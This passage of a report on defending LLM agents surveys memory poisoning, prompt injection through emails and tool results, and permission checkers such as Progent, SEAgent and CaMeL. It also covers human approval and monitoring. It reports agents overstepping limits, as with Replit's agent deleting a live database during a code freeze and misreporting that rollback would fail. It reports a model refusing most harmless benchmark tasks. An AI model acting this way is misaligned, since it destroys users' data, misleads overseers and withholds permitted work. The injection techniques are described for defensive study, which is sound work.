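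Compaction can also remove the user's own restrictions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced a test of this, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that summaries in that test kept an average of only 17 percent of users' restrictions. Extracting the restrictions and storing them separately preserved most of them. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite a February 2026 case, with no attacker involved, in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting and deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

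### Labels, and what distrust costs

An origin label records who supplied a claim and what the agent may use it for. Zhan and colleagues compared labels with simpler precautions by giving seven models the same notes in different forms.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
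| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the lowest label of any source in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its own correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning halved both unauthorised and useful actions. Giving every note the lowest label made memory nearly useless. Only labels specific to each claim made the models more selective, and descriptions in words worked poorly in place of separate labels.

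The researchers also tested a complete system in which a model identified the source of each note and the program assigned the label. In 350 cases, unauthorised actions fell from 59 to 0, while completed authorised tasks went from 139 to 140. The 70 cases kept aside for the final test are stronger evidence. Unauthorised actions in those cases fell from 10 to 0, but 70 cases are too few to rule out a small failure rate.

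### Limiting, expiring and undoing entries

A company can also restrict what the agent may save. The purchasing agent might keep employees' preferences and past orders, while suppliers' bank details stay in a register that only the finance department can edit. Dash and colleagues recommend such precise limits, along with a check between the model's decision to save something and the actual save. With these restrictions, the agent will sometimes fail to keep a detail that would have helped. HERMES saves information readily, which is meant to make it better at long tasks but also makes it easier to poison.

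Expiry can improve an agent's memory even when nobody is attacking it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept the agent accurate. But an attacker could exploit such removal by adding a false claim that displaces a true one, so a safer rule lets a new entry replace an old one only if its source is at least as trusted.

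A company also can't count on a poisoned entry losing its influence over time. Yang and colleagues found that this influence declined over dozens of tasks in four memory systems but held steady in Letta, at around 15 percent of tasks. If the agent copies an old claim into a new note, the note should keep the original date. Otherwise, each copy will make the claim look new again.

Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That may catch an entry praising an unfamiliar company, but a reviewer would probably keep the note about Harbour Paper unless it mentioned the brochure. Reviewers have limited time, so they should start with saved procedures and anything that affects payments or access rights.

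Deleting the original poisoned entry may not undo the damage. In MemoryDojo, agents sometimes copied the poison into new notes after acting on it. These copies appeared in 18 to 40 percent of the later sessions in which the agent retrieved any poison, depending on the memory system, even before the researchers tailored the text. To remove every copy, the company needs a record of which notes were based on which, or a saved version of the memory from before the first poisoned entry. Restoring the saved version also discards every good note written after it was saved.

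A third option is to rebuild the memory from the original conversations. Cerruti and colleagues tested this without an attacker, on memories that recorded changing permissions. When a model updated structured notes step by step, agents carried out 27.7 percent of unauthorised requests. Rebuilding the notes from the full history at regular intervals reduced that share to 4.3 percent, but the model had to read up to three times as much text. After an attack, whoever rebuilds the memory must first remove the poisoned document from the history, or the false claim may return.

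### A true fact from an untrusted source

Suppose Harbour Paper really changes banks and emails its new account number. If the agent ignores everything that outsiders write, the company will keep paying a closed account, but if the agent accepts the email, a forger can redirect the next payment by sending a similar email. The proof by Fei and colleagues applies here because a careful forgery may look the same as the real email.

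Under Zhan and colleagues' approach, an agent can store a claim with its source and mention it when relevant, but it needs the user's authorisation before acting on it. This avoids having to judge whether the claim is true. The purchasing agent could note that an email reported a new account and ask the finance department to confirm it. An employee would then call Harbour Paper on the number already on file.

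Searching for more evidence is a weaker check, because an attacker can plant several pages that support each other. Bi and colleagues found that agents were worse at recognising false evidence when it appeared better corroborated. The phone call takes a few minutes, which is reasonable before redirecting every future payment. For a claim about delivery times, the company may prefer to let the agent rely on the brochure and accept that its paper will occasionally arrive late.

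## Limiting permissions and tracking untrusted data

Having the finance department confirm a supplier's new bank account protects the example company only if the purchasing agent cannot pay that account without the confirmation. A rule in the agent's instructions cannot ensure this, because an attacker may mislead the model into ignoring it. Controls that a separate program enforces still work when that happens.

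A mail assistant can illustrate the limits of each of these controls. Suppose a company is moving office, and an employee asks the assistant to summarise this week's emails about the move and send the summary to the manager of the removal firm. One of those emails is from an outsider who has planted instructions in it. Another is from a colleague and contains the alarm code for the new building.

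### Credentials, identities and sandboxes

The mail server can issue a credential that lets the assistant read and send mail from one employee's mailbox, but not delete messages, change forwarding rules or open anyone else's mailbox. The server then refuses those requests whatever the model outputs. But a misled assistant can still read every email the employee has kept and send any of it to anybody.

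Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. The token behind the unauthorised Cline release and the session cookie behind the poisoned Red Hat packages still worked days or weeks after their exposure. Credentials that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. A fast attacker needs less time, though. A program that makes ten requests a second can make 9,000 in 15 minutes. Expiry also does little against planted text that misleads the assistant during a task, because the assistant's credential is still valid at that point.

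If each agent has its own service account, the logs can show which agent acted, and an administrator can disable one agent without stopping the rest. Someone who steals one agent's credential gets only that agent's permissions, whereas the credentials in the Zenity Labs finding on AgentCore gave access to many agents. But a separate identity does not make a request legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

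An agent may also use another agent's permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a malicious search agent that had no access to a door lock. The search agent asked the agent that controlled the lock to open the front door, and that agent opened it.

A sandbox could confine the mail assistant to the mail server, which would prevent a misled assistant from uploading the alarm code to a website. The assistant could still email the code to a stranger, because it needs access to the mail server. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) measured a similar gap in agents that operate a computer. Rules that confined an agent to approved sites stopped all five harmful requests to other sites but none of the 14 harmful operations on an approved site. Adding a list of approved operations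 for each site stopped all 19 attacks, and the legitimate tasks still worked.

A company that tests such limits should assume that the model has already failed to resist the attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so the result depends mainly on the limits, not on the model's resistance.

### Progent and the list of permitted calls

An agent's credential has to cover every task the agent might receive, but a policy checker can set narrower limits for each task. This program sits between the agent and its tools, checks every tool call against a set of rules, and blocks calls that break them.

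*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker of this kind. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the call's details, such as an email's recipient. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the checker refuses any call that no rule allows. For the office move, the rules might let the assistant search and read mail, but send mail only to the removal firm's manager.

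Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write them. The model sees the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read anything from outside. Later, a tool result may show that the task needs another tool, and the model can then propose new rules. Planted text could influence that proposal, so a logic solver compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

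A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy needs approval if it would allow even one call that the old one refused. Planted text may therefore lead the model to request wider permissions, but the model gets them only if the approver agrees.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though they approved every request for wider permissions to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the policy changes needed approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

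According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed from 79.4 to 76.3 percent when there was no attack, but raised it from 54.0 to 61.3 percent under attack. One likely reason for the increase is that when Progent refuses a call, it sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can return to that task.

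Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that try to make the agent choose a different but legitimate hotel. They state that Progent cannot stop an attacker who works within the permissions a task needs, or one who only wants to change the agent's written answer.

### Rules about who influenced an action

Progent's rules check the call itself. SEAgent, a framework that Ji and colleagues proposed in January 2026, also checks what the agent read before the call. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules governs every program, regardless of the program's own instructions.

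Before an agent starts work under SEAgent, a model labels each tool and people check the labels. The labels show, for example, whether a tool returns unfiltered outside content and how sensitive its actions are. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and document stores. Its main rule against prompt injection is to refuse a moderately or highly sensitive action if any path in the graph leads from unfiltered outside content to that action.

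SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule may let an attack through. Progent refuses such actions, so a missing rule blocks useful work.

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, compared with 39.1 percent against an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues measured useful work on other benchmarks rather than on AgentDojo, so SEAgent may have blocked some legitimate AgentDojo tasks along with the attacks. Paying a bill, for instance, requires a sensitive action based on an outside document, which SEAgent's main rule forbids.

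On the benchmark API-Bank, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. The drop was larger for tasks with two tools, from 74.4 to 50.0 percent. In another version of the benchmark, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent read Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but that would be risky because almost anyone can edit it.

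Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, replace such labels with people. Conflux permits an action only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it:

Allowed(X) = {a : P(u, a) holds for every u in X}

Here X is the set of people whose information reached the action a, and P(u, a) means person u may take that action. Adding someone to X can remove actions from the allowed set but never add any. This formalizes the rule David C relayed, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

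Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that under this rule no action exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every action passes through the checker.
2. The provenance records include everyone who influenced the action.
3. The software applies the rule correctly.
4. The action that runs is the one the checker approved, under permissions that are still current.
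5. The set X is known and contains at least one person.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. For example, a gateway might forward one person's message and withhold another's. Whoever controls the gateway has then influenced the model, but the records list only the author of the forwarded message.

The order of work also matters under Conflux. Suppose Ann may take one action and Ben another, and each action needs only that person's document. An agent that reads both documents first can take neither action. If it reads Ann's document and acts on it before turning to Ben's, it can take both. If one action needs both documents and either person lacks permission for it, the agent can't take that action in any order. The expense agent has this problem whenever it files a claim based on a hotel's receipt.

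There is less test evidence for Conflux than for the other two systems. In its AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so it never attempted an action that the checker should have stopped. The evaluation also included 351 symbolic cases run without a language model, and Conflux should have let the work go ahead in 208 of them. It allowed all 208 when it had records of who had actually contributed, but wrongly refused 35 (17 percent) when it had rougher records of everyone who might have contributed. With either kind of record, it prevented all the violations that occurred when the checker considered only the requester's permissions.

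| Checker | Attack success on AgentDojo, without and with the checker | Useful work, without and with the checker | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% of AgentDojo tasks completed | Extra model calls to write and revise the rules; no published running time |
| SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% | 73.0% and 68.3% of API-Bank tool calls correct | Rule checks of 3 to 6 milliseconds; 1.8 and 5.8 seconds for a task with one tool |
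| Conflux | No live test | No live test | No live test |

Most of SEAgent's added time comes from its memory component, not its rule checks. The researchers obtained the figure of 3 to 6 milliseconds with enforcement turned off, timing only the decision program.

### CaMeL and the plan made in advance

The checkers above decide on each action as it comes up. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), settles the possible actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. It develops an idea of Simon Willison's, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A privileged model plans the work but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The request about the office move would go as follows:

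1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a short program: find this week's emails about the move, summarise them, and send the summary to the manager's address.
2. An interpreter, which carries out the program, fetches the emails and stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter compares the summary's labels with the company's rules and sends the email if they permit it.

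The planted instructions can affect the summary, but they cannot add a step that deletes mail or sends a second message.

The labels in step 4 are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and enforces rules on where data with each label may go. A value made from several others inherits the restrictions of all of them. If R(e) is the set of people who may read email e, and S(e) is the set of sources behind it, then a summary of n emails has the labels

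R(summary) = R(e₁) ∩ R(e₂) ∩ … ∩ R(eₙ)

S(summary) = S(e₁) ∪ S(e₂) ∪ … ∪ S(eₙ)

The first label lets the company require that everyone who receives the summary be allowed to read every email used to write it. The second lets the company set rules about trust, such as a rule that the recipient of a payment must not be taken from an outsider's email.

CaMeL originally solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published newer results. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinator and gave every agent its own CaMeL. They fixed the plans but set no rules about labels. Each model attempted 97 harmless tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack.

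| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with it.

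CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's useful work by 13 points and brought no measurable gain, because no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks and not a general immunity. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is that it might stop attacks the benchmark does not contain.

Every attack that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. The coordinator put outside text into its request to a second agent, whose privileged model treated that text as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and outside data between agents separately. No attack succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's share of completed tasks fell further, to 66.0 percent. A company that splits its mail assistant into one agent that reads mail and another that sends it would need a similar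 separation.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The guarantee does not cover the truth of the data or the details the data supplies.

Ji and colleagues exploited this in a simulated home. The owner asked an agent running CaMeL to give front-door access to a daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. Planted text led the agent to use the attacker's ID instead, so it gave the attacker access while following its plan exactly. A label rule could block any ID taken from a message, but that would also block the owner's legitimate request.

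Untrusted data can also decide which branch of a plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that fake buttons on a screen can make the agent take a dangerous branch already in its plan. Plans for operating a computer need roughly ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, so an attacker has more branches to choose from. On computer-use tasks, the larger commercial models kept at most 57 percent of their performance under a version of CaMeL.

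Label rules can protect the data inside a plan, but they have drawbacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would not contain, so a fixed plan was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already included the action the attacker needed, such as a payment.

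When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without label rules on the model MiMo-v2.5, attacks of the second kind succeeded in 138 of 141 runs. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 18 of 48 tasks. The low attack rates that Peters-Gill and colleagues found without label rules are therefore weak evidence about attacks on the data inside a plan.

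CaMeL also has no proof that its labels record every influence, and Garby and colleagues found some that the labels miss. For instance, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged, but CaMeL updates a value's label only when the program changes the value. The researchers built a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that its labels capture every such influence except what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes.

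Their own agent, Randori, keeps the label rules on but lets a plan mark exceptions before it reads any untrusted data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its label rules off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's guarantee excludes this case because the user has let whoever writes the file decide the payment.

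### The mail assistant under each control

The outsider could use the email about the office move to attempt several kinds of harm. The next table covers the case where the employee typed the manager's address, the credential allows only reading and sending email, and the policy checker works like Progent.

| Aim of the planted text | Limited credential | Policy checker | Fixed plan | Fixed plan with label rules |
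|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the employee's mail | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Send the alarm code to a stranger | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Put the alarm code in the summary | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it, but also stops an honest summary |
| Put a false moving date in the summary | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The third aim gets past the policy checker because the right person receives an email that the rules allow. The fixed plan fails for a similar reason, since the quarantined model has to read the colleague's email to summarise it. The label rule works because the removal firm's manager is not allowed to read that email.

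The same rule blocks even an accurate summary that leaves out the code, because the quarantined model has read the colleague's email and the summary inherits the email's restrictions. The company could have the plan skip emails that the manager isn't allowed to read, or let the employee inspect the summary and release it. Skipping the emails is safer, because the quarantined model then never receives the code.

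None of the controls catches the false date, because the employee asked for a summary of the emails and the assistant was allowed to include the date that one of them gave. The removal vans could arrive on the wrong day as a result.

The second row changes if the address comes from an email. If the employee had written "send it to the address in their last message", an outsider who could forge that message could choose the recipient. The fixed plan would not stop this attack, and the policy checker might add the forged address to its permitted recipients if the approver agreed. Only a rule about the address's source would reliably stop the attack.

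### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test that a developer can apply before writing any detailed rules. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
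- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The mail assistant has all three properties. The company could remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or B by giving it a mailbox with nothing private in it. To restrict C, the company could let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each message. If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a fresh session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

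Meta says the rule doesn't cover several problems, including the agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, and milder results of prompt injection. The false moving date is one of these milder results, since it only puts false information in an answer. Meta also concedes that the rule doesn't suit some uses, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

The test depends on how well the developer knows what the agent can reach. A reviewer might have counted only A and C for Cline's sorting agent, because the agent reached B through the storage it shared with the release process.

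Restrictions meant to remove A can also fail to keep out untrusted data. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent reads only data from acceptable authors. The Miasma commit to Microsoft's repository might have passed such a filter because it carried a known contributor's name. A fresh session may also contain untrusted data if the agent loads notes that it saved during an earlier one.

### Who writes the rules

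All these systems need correct rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when writing them by hand. Letting a model write them saves work but introduces the model's errors.

The results for Progent suggest that imperfect rules are still useful. Shi and colleagues had several models write the policies, and attack success stayed below 5 percent with every one. Even when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, attack success fell to 2.5 percent. A company can also add a few permanent rules, which Progent applies first and which task-specific rules cannot override. Rules for the most damaging actions, such as changing access rights, are a sensible place to start.

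Conflux uses the permissions an organisation already has, so it doesn't need a new set of rules. But if an administrator has granted excessive permissions, Conflux will allow their use. A checker can also rely on the wrong text. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, the modified Progent read a summary instead of the user's own messages.

### When limits block useful work

Strict limits prevent agents from completing some useful tasks, and sometimes many. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the plan was fixed before the agent had seen the data. The expense agent's hotel charge is a typical case. If the finance system flags the claim, an ordinary agent can add a step, but one running CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for it.

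Peters-Gill and colleagues expect this loss in task completion to shrink as models improve, and their evidence partly supports this. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced completed tasks by an average of 21.6 points. GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, but Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the much older GPT-4.1. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters or protective instructions, and notes that the programs CaMeL writes are longer than ordinary tool calls.

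Restricting an agent to a fixed plan is easiest to justify where the work is predictable and an error would be disastrous. An agent that installs security patches can usually follow a plan written in advance: fetch the approved patch, test it, install it on a few machines, then on the rest. The restriction barely limits such an agent, and it would keep text in a patch's description from adding a step that deletes logs. A research assistant that follows one source to the next would lose much more flexibility, but it can usually do without administrative privileges.

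### When the checker itself changes

A checker gives no protection against someone who can rewrite it. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the agent's model or its standing instructions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt assume that the attacker cannot reach the permissions, the checker or the provenance records. The file replacement in Dialogflow CX and the altered Codex settings in Forever Security's test showed that such assumptions can fail.

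The company should therefore run the checker under an account that the agent cannot use, and store the rules where neither the agent nor any one of its maintainers can change them alone. Like any other code, a policy file should go through two-person review and be compared with an approved hash. Every action also has to pass through the checker. Progent can run as a separate proxy without changing the agent, but then it cannot check built-in tools whose calls bypass the proxy.

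Users can weaken a checker without meaning harm. When SEAgent asks a user about a suspicious action, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the original rules. An expiry date on such exceptions would limit the effect of a careless click.

Any single checker may fail, so the limits should not all depend on the same program. If the mail server enforces the credential's limits, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and a separate service checks each call, an attacker who rewrites that service's rules still cannot use the assistant to delete mail.

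## Human approval, monitoring and recovery

Even with narrow permissions, an agent has the powers its job requires, such as the patching agent's power over every machine. To limit the harm from these powers, the company needs something outside the agent that can stop or reverse a harmful act, so that the fourth condition no longer holds.

Suppose the patching agent starts to install a faulty patch on 1,000 machines. An approver who reads the test results and refuses the patch prevents the harm. If nobody refuses it, monitoring can alert the staff after the first 20 machines fail. An engineer can then halt the agent to protect the other 980, and staff can restore the 20 from backups. A company can have some of these abilities and lack others; for example, an alert at 3 a.m. achieves little if nobody on duty has authority to halt the agent.

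### Which actions can be undone

The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Four common actions show how much reversibility varies.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What it needs beforehand | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a versioned file | Yes, often within minutes | Earlier versions that the agent cannot delete | Effects on anything that used the altered file |
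| Deleting a database | Yes, from a backup | A recent backup outside the agent's reach | The loss of changes made since the backup |
| Publishing a package | Partly | The right to withdraw it and a way to warn users | Copies that users have already installed |
| Disclosing a secret | No | A quick way to replace the secret | Whatever others did with it or still know |

The Amazon Q case belongs in the third row. AWS could withdraw the altered version, but it had to ask customers to delete their copies. In the last row, recovery depends largely on the kind of secret disclosed. Changing a password makes the disclosed one useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for a patient's medical history.

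An action's place in the table also depends on the agent's other permissions. If an agent can delete both a database and its backups, the deletion may be permanent.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Human approval comes before an action, so it suits actions that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for resetting systems, deleting critical records and transferring data out of the network. The directorate also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In the patching example, this would have given someone the chance to refuse the insider's request. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

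Claude Code's users accept 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

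| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The other 110 commands would have got past both.

Anthropic attributes the poor results largely to habit. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. But even early on, they missed about five out of six. Sending people fewer requests would help, but would not be enough if they still couldn't tell a dangerous command from an ordinary one.

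The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature it was about to turn on by default. Its evidence from real use also favors the automatic check but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful act that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

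The automatic check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested it with artificial attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. But when an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude chose an administrative role with full control of the cloud account, the check caught the mismatch before the role took effect.

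For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6 percent detection rate unless those reviews are more careful than the ones in the experiment. They may well be, since a specialist who examines one change a week can give it more attention than a tester clicking through dozens of commands can give each one, but the experiment did not measure this. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage in one test.

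### Actions that never reach a person

Human approval cannot help if the program does not ask for it, and users sometimes turn off some or all of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests bypassed.

In other cases, the supplier has misjudged which actions are safe. AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) covers several such errors in Amazon Q and in Kiro, AWS's code editor with a built-in agent. Planted text could lead the agents to take harmful actions without the user's confirmation. Some of these actions used everyday commands for searching files or checking a connection, which a designer might reasonably have classed as harmless. AWS also warned that some commands could be disguised,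 so a developer who saw one might not have recognised it.

AWS fixed the problems between 17 July and 1 August 2025 by making the programs require user confirmation before acting. In Kiro, the new confirmation applies only in Supervised mode, so developers who choose the more independent Autopilot mode do not get it. For everyone else, each additional request leaves less attention for the others.

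### A request worth reading

Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run single commands. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and one plan can replace dozens of requests. But many users probably rejected plans because they wanted a different design, so the higher rate doesn't prove that people find dangers more often in plans than in commands.

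An approver needs to know what will change, how much of it, and whether it can be undone. A request that reads "Delete 1,200 customer records from the live database; last backup at 2 a.m." provides this information, unlike "Run this database command?" The harness should generate the description from the tool call itself, because a misled model might describe a deletion as routine cleanup.

The approver also needs something to check the request against, such as the phone number already on file for Harbour Paper, because an employee who has only the agent's message can do little more than guess whether the request is genuine.

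Some actions should not be open to approval during ordinary work. Anthropic's automatic check is designed never to allow certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command personally, which is a more deliberate step than clicking "yes".

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Agents can do the same kind of harm without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log includes one agent that deleted shared code branches after misinterpreting an instruction and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. The best-known case happened in July 2025 at Replit, whose agent builds software from users' descriptions.

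Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's AI agent in a 12-day experiment. The agent deleted his live production database after he had declared a code freeze, which meant it was to change nothing. The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Particle.news' *Replit CEO Apologizes and Rolls Out Guardrails After AI Deleted Production Database*.

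The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. The AI Incident Database reproduces his later post saying that the rollback did work. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the restoration from a backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination", while Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In all of these accounts, he got the data back. If he had accepted the agent's answer, he might have abandoned recoverable data. Staff should therefore look for backups themselves instead of asking the agent that caused the damage.

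A rollback can also remove work that the user wants to keep. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback undoes edits by both the user and the agent, along with database changes and the agent's record of the conversation.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones, to keep agents from reaching live data while they work on a program. NDTV reports that Masad also pointed to one-click restoration from backups, promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code, and offered Lemkin a refund. Particle.news lists an enforced code freeze among the new safeguards.

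Separating the databases matters most, because it removes a permission from the agent. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Backups and separate databases protect against both mistakes and attacks, so a company can justify their cost even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

### Who acted, and for whom

People have to notice an act before they can stop or undo it. If a log entry recorded only that the expense agent changed an employee's access rights, an investigator would learn little, because the agent works for 400 people. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a purchasing agent with broad access, payments that an intruder approves look legitimate in the logs because they appear under the agent's trusted identity.

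A useful log entry includes the agent, the person it was acting for, the request, the exact action, and the rule or approver that allowed it. The person's name can still mislead an investigator. If text planted on a hotel receipt caused the change, the entry would list the employee who submitted the receipt, even though that employee did nothing wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends also recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, which would help the investigator trace the change to the receipt.

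In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised making logs immutable where possible. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants companies to keep the agent's transcripts together with access logs and network traffic records from the surrounding environment. An altered agent may leave a misleading transcript, but it has less influence over records kept by a separate network device.

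People can't read all of an agent's logs as they arrive, because agents act faster than people can follow and the logs are long and repetitive. Companies therefore rely on programs that raise an alert when an action looks unusual. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms when agents take thousands of actions. Anthropic's automatic check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff's work. If a monitoring program had the same error rate and sent every warning to a person, that person would receive 40 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless actions.

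Alerts on a few rare and serious actions produce less noise. The expense agent files claims all day but should almost never create a credential, change its own permissions or touch a backup, so an alert on any of these deserves immediate attention. The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, so the response doesn't have to wait for a person. A false alarm then interrupts real work, but stopping an expense agent for a few hours does little harm. The NCSC says companies may want to run early experiments during office hours, when people are there to respond.

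### Ten minutes and eight hours

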